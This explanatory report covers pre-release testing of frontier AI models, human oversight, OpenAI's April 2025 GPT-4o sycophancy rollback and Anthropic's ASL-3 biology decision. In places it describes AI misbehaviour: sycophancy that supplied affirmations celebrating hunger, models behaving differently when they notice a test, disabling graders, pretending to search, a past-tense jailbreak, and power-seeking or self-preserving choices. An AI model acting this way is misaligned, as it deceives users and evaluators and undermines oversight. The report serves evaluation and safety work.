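# Testing AI Systems Before Deployment and Keeping Human Oversight Meaningful

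## What testing, containment and human oversight are

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, rely on testing, containment and human oversight to keep those models from doing harm. Testing means finding out what a model can do and how it tends to behave before people depend on it. Containment is the set of technical limits on which files, networks and accounts a model can reach during training and tests. Human oversight is people's ability to understand, correct and stop an AI system while it is in use. All three are still new as engineering practices. NIST, the American standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that closed in March 2026, that consistent evaluation practices were only beginning to emerge.

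### One model, from training to release

A model is first trained to predict how text continues, using a very large collection of text. In later rounds, people rate its answers or a program scores its finished tasks, and the developer adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. In these rounds the model often works as an agent, pursuing a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent that writes and runs its own code can damage anything it can access, so developers run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with restricted rights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that an agent cut off from the outside world cannot do tasks that depend on it. Anyone who wants to train or test an agent on realistic work therefore has a reason to open some connections, and then has to guard each one.

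Testing begins well before there is anything to release. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a catalogue of possible practices for the first AI Safety Summit, suggests that developers assess risks before they even develop a model, because a dangerous model can do harm even if its developer never releases it. Someone may leak the model, or steal it by copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

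The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff use a model, often before its public release. The UK government also listed this stage among those where harm can occur. Outsiders see little of it. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they sell, so the most capable model at a given time may be overseen only by the people who built it.

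Before public release, the developer tests the model again and chooses safeguards, which are measures that limit harm from a model: refusals, filters, monitoring, access rules and security. It usually reports on both the tests and the safeguards in a system card. The developer can release the model in stages, starting with a small group of users. Testing continues after release because a model that gains new tools or further training may also gain new abilities. The UK officials suggested a new risk assessment in such cases.

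### Kinds of test

A capability test measures what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. A conduct test, also called a propensity evaluation, measures what the model tends to do, for example whether it deceives its users or exceeds its instructions. Safeguard tests measure whether refusals and filters stop someone who is trying to get past them. Uplift studies compare how well people do a task with the model versus with the other tools they have, such as an internet search.

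Suppose a developer worries that a model might break into computer networks. To test capability, testers build a practice network, give the model suitable tools, switch off its refusals and see how far it gets. To test conduct, they give it a routine administrative task that it could finish faster by using somebody else's account, and watch whether it does. To test the safeguards, they take the product as customers will receive it and try to talk it into an attack. A good result on one test is little guide to the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how control over AI might fail, makes this point about capability and conduct, noting that showing a system can complete a task is weak evidence about when it will attempt it.

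Test awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a particular problem for conduct tests. These tests are meant to show what a model does when nobody is examining it, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell tests from real use. Testers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, warns that a model may have noticed the test without writing that it did.

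In red-teaming, a group of people or automated systems acts as an adversary to find a system's weaknesses. NAAIMES uses the term as another name for safeguard testing, while the British AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, had its red teams probe a model's capabilities as well as break its safeguards. Unlike a fixed list of questions, a red team can adapt to the system it is testing, but the outcome depends heavily on who is on the team, how many rounds they get and which tools the model has. Bengio and colleagues caution against treating a red-team exercise that finds few or no weaknesses as proof of low risk. They have reason to be cautious, since one public initiative collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

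### Elicitation

Elicitation is the work testers do to bring out a model's full ability. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as writing better prompts, giving the model access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of many attempts, and having several copies of the model criticise one another's work. The institute says these techniques can improve a model as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training. It does not name the research behind that range, so the figure is best read as an order of magnitude.

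The number of attempts can change a test's result. If a model solves a task on average once in twenty tries, a tester who tries once has a 95% chance of recording a failure. With twenty independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A success, provided it is genuine, shows that the model has the ability, but a failure shows only that these testers did not bring it out with their tools and budget. A more persistent user might still succeed.

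Tests can also overestimate a model's abilities. Testers who keep adjusting their prompts until the score rises may end up with prompts that work only on those questions. NAAIMES therefore recommends splitting the questions into three sets: a handful for first experiments, most of the rest for tuning, and a final 20 to 30% that nobody looks at until the tuning is over. A model may also score well by finding the answers online or disabling the checks that grade its work, which is another reason to sandbox it carefully and read the logs.

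The network's guidance mainly covers automatically graded capability tests. It leaves conduct, safeguards, uplift and agents to other documents, though much of the difficulty now involves agents. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) identifies agents as the priority for the network's next round of work.

### From a test result to a safeguard

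A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. To set one, the developer starts with a threat model, which is a plausible path to severe harm, such as a novice building a biological weapon with a model's help. The developer then works out what the model would have to be able to do, designs tests to detect that ability, and commits in advance to a response. Bengio and colleagues call this an if-then commitment. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use such weapons, the developer will add security, restrict deployment and monitor use in real time.

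*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, compares the published policies of twelve developers. Nine contain capability thresholds, eleven include security for the model weights, and all twelve include safeguards on deployment. Weight security and deployment safeguards address different dangers, because a filter on the developer's own service has no effect on a stolen copy run elsewhere. Nine policies set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development, if safeguards are not ready. OpenAI's policy, for example, has an upper threshold that calls for safeguards even during development. These counts are as of December 2025 and may change, since all twelve policies provide for their own revision.

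A model's abilities can jump between one round of tests and the next, so the UK government suggested buffers, which are lower thresholds that trigger action before the model reaches the level that matters. Once the safeguards are in place, the developer has to judge the remaining risk. Some policies refer at this step to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

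Whether safeguards are applied can depend on who bears the burden of proof. Amazon's policy promises safeguards once evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers went further in 2025 and applied stronger safeguards because they could not rule out a crossing. A half-hearted attempt to elicit a model's capabilities would keep safeguards from coming into force under Amazon's rule, but not under the stricter one, because the doubt would remain. Yet METR found a commitment to full elicitation in only seven of the twelve policies. Magic and xAI, which rely heavily on benchmark scores to apply their thresholds, are not among the seven.

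Outsiders also have no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Bengio and colleagues add that the policies, unlike safety rules in aviation or nuclear power, typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk.

### What tests miss

Some failures appear only once a model is in use. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the originals. A developer who looked only at the benchmarks would have seen no reason to withhold them. In other work, researchers got past a model's safety training by rewriting a harmful request in the past tense, a gap that is hard to anticipate, though easy to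 close once known.

The tested system may also differ from the one people use. Customers connect a model to their own files, give it permissions and combine it with other software. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that one source of weak control is a safeguard that nobody has tested with the permissions and components used in deployment. Testers cannot try every combination, and human oversight is meant to cover the rest.

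### Three arrangements of oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence the system's actions or their effects. In practice, that person usually has one of three roles.

In the closest form of supervision, a person must approve each action before the system takes it, as when a coding agent asks permission to run a command. Engineers call this a human in the loop. With a human on the loop, the system acts without waiting for approval while a person watches and can intervene. In the loosest arrangement, a person decides in advance what the system may access or spend and audits the records afterwards, but does not supervise individual actions.

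Requiring a person to approve each action offers the most protection in theory, but the system can then work only as fast as its supervisor. Supervisors are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. A person who watches the system instead must stay attentive through long stretches in which nothing happens. Setting limits and auditing later can cover thousands of actions a day, but an audit cannot restore a deleted database, so most of the protection has to come from the limits. Whoever sets them must already know roughly what could go wrong.

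### What "meaningful" demands

The demand that human involvement be meaningful comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, and from 2014 diplomats discussed the phrase at United Nations talks in Geneva. The group wanted to exclude control in name only, such as when a soldier presses the fire button whenever a computer prompts him but has no basis for judging the target.

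The same worry applies to a clerk who approves whatever a screen recommends. Sterz and colleagues use "effective" oversight as a synonym for "meaningful" oversight. Since the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, they identify four conditions a person must meet to reduce it reliably.

The first condition is causal power, the ability to change the outcome. A worker beside a factory robot has it only if the stop button works. The second is epistemic access, the authors' term for knowing enough about the situation. An office manager who signs off a list of payments but sees only the total can refuse them, but can't tell when to do so. The third is self-control. The authors' example is a person who minds a fleet of self-driving vehicles on a shift so uneventful that any normal person's attention would wander, which is more the fault of the job than of the employee. The fourth is fitting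 intentions, meaning that the person has to want to reduce the risk. A recruiter who must keep a hiring tool fair, but whose boss wants only the candidates with the highest scores, has a motive to let an unfair ranking stand.

On one account, people are morally responsible when they have power, knowledge and self-control. An employer who appoints a supervisor without these has therefore found someone to blame but has not reduced the risk. People in that position seem to sense this. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one. The result is about what people felt and doesn't show how well they would have supervised.

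The conditions are hard to maintain, and a better system can make this harder. Sterz and colleagues observe that when a machine is nearly always right, people can rationally turn their attention to something else, and they then miss its rare errors. Requiring people to explain their decisions may make them more attentive, but if only overrides require a written report, people may stop overriding. Other remedies look more promising, such as letting people reach a judgement before they see the machine's answer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) extends the four conditions to the supervisor's working day, on the grounds that a job people find worthwhile is more likely to keep their attention and goodwill.

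Critics doubt that any of this is enough. Organisations often adopt a system because they expect it to outperform their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. The evidence that Sterz and colleagues review is mixed, with some operators catching the system's errors and others accepting them. Sterz and colleagues also leave open how much power or knowledge overseers need in a given setting. That depends in part on what the developer has already dealt with, since supervisors don't have to catch dangers that tests and safeguards have removed. Release decisions, containment failures and daily practice in 2025 and 2026 tested which problems can be settled before release and which are left for people to catch afterwards.

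## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: harmful behaviour that release tests missed

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. The updated model also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the episode, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

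OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared on 29 April and was short. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May. It was longer, and described the release checks and why the company went ahead with the update. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, called the first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

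### How the fault got into the model

OpenAI had changed GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness several times since its launch in May 2024. For each update, staff tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them. During training, reward signals score the model's answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The relative weight of these signals affects how the finished model behaves.

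The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is useful, but people tend to reward answers that agree with them. Other changes involved fresher data and the model's memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Neither account includes an experiment that separates the causes.

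### Four checks and a decision

The first tests were automated and used fixed sets of questions to measure mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

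Experienced model designers also tried the model by hand, in sessions that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". They judged it against the Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had not listed it among the things to check in these sessions. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

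The safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user, along with answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. OpenAI does not report that they found a problem. A sycophantic model can harm a well-meaning user through a series of replies that each sound supportive. OpenAI also measured some kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, but mainly to track progress over time rather than to stop a launch.

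Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version while others kept the old one. It compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. This was weak reassurance, because thumbs ratings had also helped to train the model. If training had taught the model to win approval at the expense of honesty, that change would have looked like an improvement in the A/B test.

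OpenAI had good test results, but a few experts were uneasy about the update. It launched because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. A company that stopped for every objection as vague as the experts' would release very little, but delaying this update would have done little harm because the previous version still worked.

### Rollback and new rules

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Staff watched early use and feedback for the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they started a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

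Developers can limit this kind of damage by releasing a new version to a small share of users first and widening access in steps. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI, so a first step of 1% would have exposed at most five million of them. The delay between steps helps only if the developer's measurements can detect the harm. OpenAI's A/B test was already a small first step, and its results supported a wider release. Rolling back an update changes the model's later replies but cannot undo decisions that people have already made on its advice.

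In its second account, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase. It would announce even subtle updates, having released this one without notice. The change to launch blocking matters most, because testers had raised a concern in April but it had no formal weight against the metrics.

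### How much a clean test can show

Even a dedicated sycophancy test with no failures would have left some doubt, because a run of clean results only puts an upper limit on how often a model fails. If the model fails each test independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to doctors and surgeons reading reports of treatments without complications.

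After 10,000 tests with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. At that rate, 100 million conversations would produce 30,000 failures. The true number could be much lower, or zero, but the tests cannot rule out 30,000. Lowering the bound to 30 failures would take ten million tests with no failures.

The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the conversations people will have, and that testers recognise a failure when they see one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, warns that a report of zero adverse events means little unless readers know how thoroughly anyone looked. If a grader catches only half of the failures, the bound after 10,000 clean tests doubles to 0.06%, and if it catches none, the tests provide no bound.

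Both assumptions failed in the GPT-4o case. People had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had seen much less of a year earlier, and its automated tests were not broad or deep enough to reflect this. The A/B test used real conversations, but its metrics could not distinguish a helpful answer from a flattering one. The fault was not especially rare, since OpenAI's staff recognised it after a weekend of ordinary use. Running a hundred times as many tests of the same kinds would probably have produced the same good scores.

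### Forecasting failures too rare to see

When testers know which failure to look for, the main obstacle is sample size. Evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to extrapolate from one scale to the other. The method relies on language models choosing their words partly at random, so the same query may produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. The paper calls the probability of the harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. This probability can be measurable even for a query that has never visibly failed, so testers can learn which queries came closest to failing from a test set with no failures.

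Much of the danger lies in the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). They write Q(*n*) for the score that only one query in *n* reaches. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, suggests that for large *n* these scores approximately follow a straight line:

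log(1/*n*) = *a* × Q(*n*) + *b*

The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test set, then extend the line to the size of the deployment.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the riskiest 1 in 100 queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 has a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60. A test with 1,000 queries could therefore show no failures and still give reason to expect that 100,000 queries would include a jailbreak that gets past the model's refusals about once in 60 attempts.

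A harmful answer can also become likely over many queries even if no single query is likely to produce one. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated large numbers of requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes less work than sampling and grading many replies. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes and models they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or roughly fiftyfold, so some misses were very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared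 with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates matter because they make a model look safer than it is.

The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions under different system prompts. Those forecasts were fairly accurate too, but the tests used synthetic multiple-choice questions, and a model's choice between two options may be weak evidence of how it would act in open-ended work.

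The method can only measure the probability of a failure that someone has already defined. It also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. They may differ in deployment, because users may find new uses for a model and attackers adapt to its refusals, but the experiments did not examine this case. The largest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude, well short of what a deployment with billions of queries would require. The method would have done little to help with GPT-4o, because OpenAI had no sycophancy test from which to extrapolate.

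A later paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), describes a way to estimate with fewer samples how likely a given query is to produce a harmful answer. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to create a version that gives harmful answers more often, sample from that version, and reweight the results to estimate the original model's probability. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answers.

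*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only a model's replies, so outsiders could use it on a commercial product. The method estimates the probability of a severe failure through a series of milder ones. If one prompt in ten produces a long reply, and one in ten of those produces a very long reply, then one prompt in a hundred produces a very long reply, and further steps give estimates for rarer events. The method estimated how often models gave excessively long replies, using as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts are artificial strings of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, and the researchers warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

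### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has since worked to make its tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying information, deletes the old model's last reply and has the unreleased model write a new one. Another model then grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, while an automated audit looks for new ones. Because the conversations are real, they include uses that nobody thought to write a test for. Models also rarely take the conversations for tests.

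In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations to compare simulation-based forecasts for several GPT-5 models with what happened after release. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least that factor between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The largest error concerned using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, which engineers may be able to reduce.

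OpenAI does not expect the replay method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The method also regenerates only one reply at a time, so it cannot fully capture how a user and a flattering model influence each other over a long exchange.

The same work partly shows whether OpenAI kept its promises of 2025. By GPT-5.4, the company was measuring 20 kinds of misbehaviour before and after release. Sycophancy has no category of its own, and the closest is emotional reliance, in which a model encourages harmful dependence on itself. OpenAI's release process had not covered this harm in April 2025. Williams and colleagues forecast 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies, a small improvement on the previous model's 12.6. The rate in real use was 32.1, about two and a half times the previous model's.

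## Anthropic's ASL-3 decision: biology tests and the protection of model weights

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, with stronger safeguards than its earlier models had. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed them, but its staff could not rule out that the model would help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI, by contrast, had released its GPT-4o update a month earlier despite the unease of some testers.

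The safeguards came from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules the company first published in September 2023. The policy matched capability thresholds with AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic's earlier models had all run under ASL-2, which included training a model to refuse dangerous requests and defending its weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 required more protection against both misuse and theft. It applied to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

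Anthropic focused its own tests on biology, where the worst outcome is a pandemic. For chemistry, it drew on the work of the British and American government institutes, and an agency of the US Department of Energy assessed nuclear and radiological risks.

### Questions, tasks and people

In the system card for Opus 4, Anthropic distinguished tests that can rule a danger out from tests that can rule it in. A rule-out test is fairly easy, so a model that fails it is probably too weak to be dangerous. A rule-in test is much harder and usually involves people working with the model. Most of the tests were rule-out tests. Passing one does not show that a model is dangerous, but it means the developer cannot use that test as evidence that the model is safe.

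Question sets are the easiest tests to run. The Virology Capabilities Test gives the model questions with images and requires it to pick every correct statement and no wrong one. Human experts average 22.1%. Opus 4 beat them, but so had its predecessor Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2, so the test could no longer separate worrying models from others. Another set had 33 questions about biological weapons, written by specialists at the consultancy Deloitte. Opus 4 outperformed experts on 17, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and well short of Anthropic's threshold of 27. Anthropic gave little weight to this result either, because the grades depended heavily on human judgement.

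In two longer tasks, the model worked as an agent on a virology project, planning the work and writing laboratory protocols. A score below 50% ruled out the danger, a score above 80% ruled it in, and anything between called for more tests. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model tested alongside it, scored 55% and 64%. These figures count the best of five attempts, which probably overstates how much either model would help a novice, who could not tell which attempt was right. For this reason, Anthropic preferred the average to the best of 30 attempts on a different biology test.

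Deloitte's specialists also spent three days questioning the models, including versions without refusals. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon. But it made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

The remaining test was an uplift trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had the internet, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans. Average scores were 25% for the control group, 42% for the group with Sonnet 4 and 63% for the group with Opus 4. Anthropic reported the Opus 4 result as an uplift of 2.53 times. It had decided beforehand that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Although the Opus 4 result was below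 2.8 and every participant's plan contained critical failures, Anthropic judged it too close to that threshold to rule out the danger.

That was a sensible reading with groups this small. Anthropic gave a spread of ±13 points around both the 25% and the 63%. If these are standard deviations, which is the most favourable interpretation, and each group had ten members, the standard error of each average is 13/√10, or about 4 points. A rough 95% interval for the uplift then runs from 1.8 to 3.6, and the bar of 2.8 is well inside it.

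Although the trial could have reassured Anthropic, no result could have reached the upper bar, the level of uplift that the company associated with significant risk. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone else would have given only a fourfold uplift.

### Why "cannot rule out" was enough

Anthropic announced the decision in *Activating ASL3 protections*. According to the announcement, the higher standard applies both to models that have reached a threshold and to models that the company has not yet found to be sufficiently far below it. Opus 4's mixed results left it unclear whether the model was far enough below the threshold, while Sonnet 4 stayed under ASL-2 because its results were clearly lower.

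The test results were only part of the reason for the decision. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that after releasing Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to protect its next leading model more strongly, whether or not tests showed the need. It wanted to get the protections working and learn from their faults before depending on them. It also reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

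Adding unnecessary safeguards would do far less harm than omitting necessary ones. Unnecessary safeguards would use some extra computing power and sometimes block a legitimate biology question, but if necessary ones were missing, somebody might use the model in an attack that no later update could undo. Erring on the side of protection is easy to defend when it requires so little. It is harder to defend when it means holding a model back for months while competitors carry on, which is the problem that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy in 2026.

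OpenAI reasoned similarly in July 2025. As a precaution, it treated its new ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology under its own threshold system, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

Such decisions depend on the quality of the tests behind them, and few developers had tried human uplift trials, the more demanding kind. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers, listed a trial for Anthropic and none for the other six. Three weeks after the release of Opus 4, Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, questioned whether the developers' tests captured the danger at all. All of Anthropic's tests took place on a screen. An attacker also needs materials, persistence and tacit knowledge, which is skill learned through hands-on practice. Anthropic acknowledged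 that this made a written plan a much weaker measure. It had also found that experts disagreed about how big an obstacle tacit knowledge is.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language models help novices in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people came to a site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Both groups had first taken a four-hour course in using language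 models.

The participants had five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing the virus and measuring RNA. The researchers chose a harmless virus that is common in gene therapy. Participants received safety training, a goal for each task and a stock list that included irrelevant materials. Nobody taught them the methods, and they could try as often as they liked.

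Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial began. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the trial and advised on its design but had no authority over the design.

The main outcome was completing all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) did so. The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). No single task showed a significant difference either. Cell culture came closest, with success rates of 68.8% in the AI group and 55.3% in the other (*P* = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was larger and statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%). However, this was one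 of several comparisons, and it excluded everyone who had dropped out.

Only nine people finished the central tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they observed in the internet group, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

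To get more out of the data, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. They did this post hoc, after seeing the results, which gives an analyst more freedom and so calls for more caution. They estimated that AI help makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches that of the main outcome by coincidence.)

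A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, if the statistical model's assumptions hold. Suppose that 20 in 100 novices succeed at a task with the internet alone. The best estimate is then that 28 would succeed with AI, with an interval from about 15 to 52. On these figures, a fivefold uplift is very unlikely. A doubling is quite possible, as is no effect or even a small loss, though the researchers put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. The interval applies only to the people, tasks and AI models studied, not to newer models or to users who are better at getting help from them.

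The AI group did get further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed the step. The estimated probability that AI helped people reach later steps ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task. Participants with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. With more time, more of them might have finished the tasks, but the trial ended too early to tell.

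The transcripts help explain why more people did not finish. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often gave wrong sequences and materials, which a novice has little chance of noticing. People who used the models more did no better in cell culture than people who used them less, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. As the weeks passed, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

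### Does the trial tell against the precaution?

The trial's result is evidence against the larger fears. Beforehand, subject experts and forecasters with strong records had predicted that 27% of the AI group, or about 21 people, would complete the central tasks, but only four did. The models of 2025 did not turn these novices into competent virologists, despite what the question sets might have suggested.

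Anthropic had made the weaker claim that it could not rule out a significant contribution, and the trial could not rule one out either. Hong and colleagues advise against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Their participants worked only during the sessions and were not allowed to study at home, whereas a determined attacker could spend a year on the project. But the trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the laboratory was fully equipped and nobody had to buy materials discreetly or combine the separate tasks into one project.

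On balance, the result makes it less likely that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but it does not provide the assurance that the policy required for going without ASL-3. It also came nine months after the decision. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) complained that stronger models are already available by the time laboratory studies produce results.

### Biology and chemistry tests in 2026

By then, Anthropic's models were in what it described as a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. They passed most tests that are quick and easy to run, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that a model was low-risk, but passing these tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high.

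Anthropic also redrew its thresholds. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that the 2026 policy separates known chemical and biological weapons from novel ones and drops radiological and nuclear weapons as a category. In the system cards, CB-1 is the level for known weapons and CB-2 the level for novel ones. The two levels need different tests because helping a novice repeat what others have done is a different ability from helping an expert invent something. Anthropic had already tested whether its models could help experts in 2025, but with weak measures such as unusual questions about harmless organisms. The threshold for novel weapons has been hard to define, and Anthropic revised it again in May 2026 to match the feared scenario more closely.

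Anthropic continued to run uplift trials for CB-1. *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on the system card for the 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, reports one in virology. People who worked with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent. Plans with four critical failures would still not work as written, but the number is falling from one model to the next.

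In October 2026, the company Scale AI and the American government's AI testing centre at NIST published DualChem, a public test of 600 questions about ordinary chemistry that someone could also misuse. It avoids openly harmful requests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models, which typically answered half of the questions correctly. The best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question was dual-use, and whether they answered did not depend on how the risk compared with the benefit.

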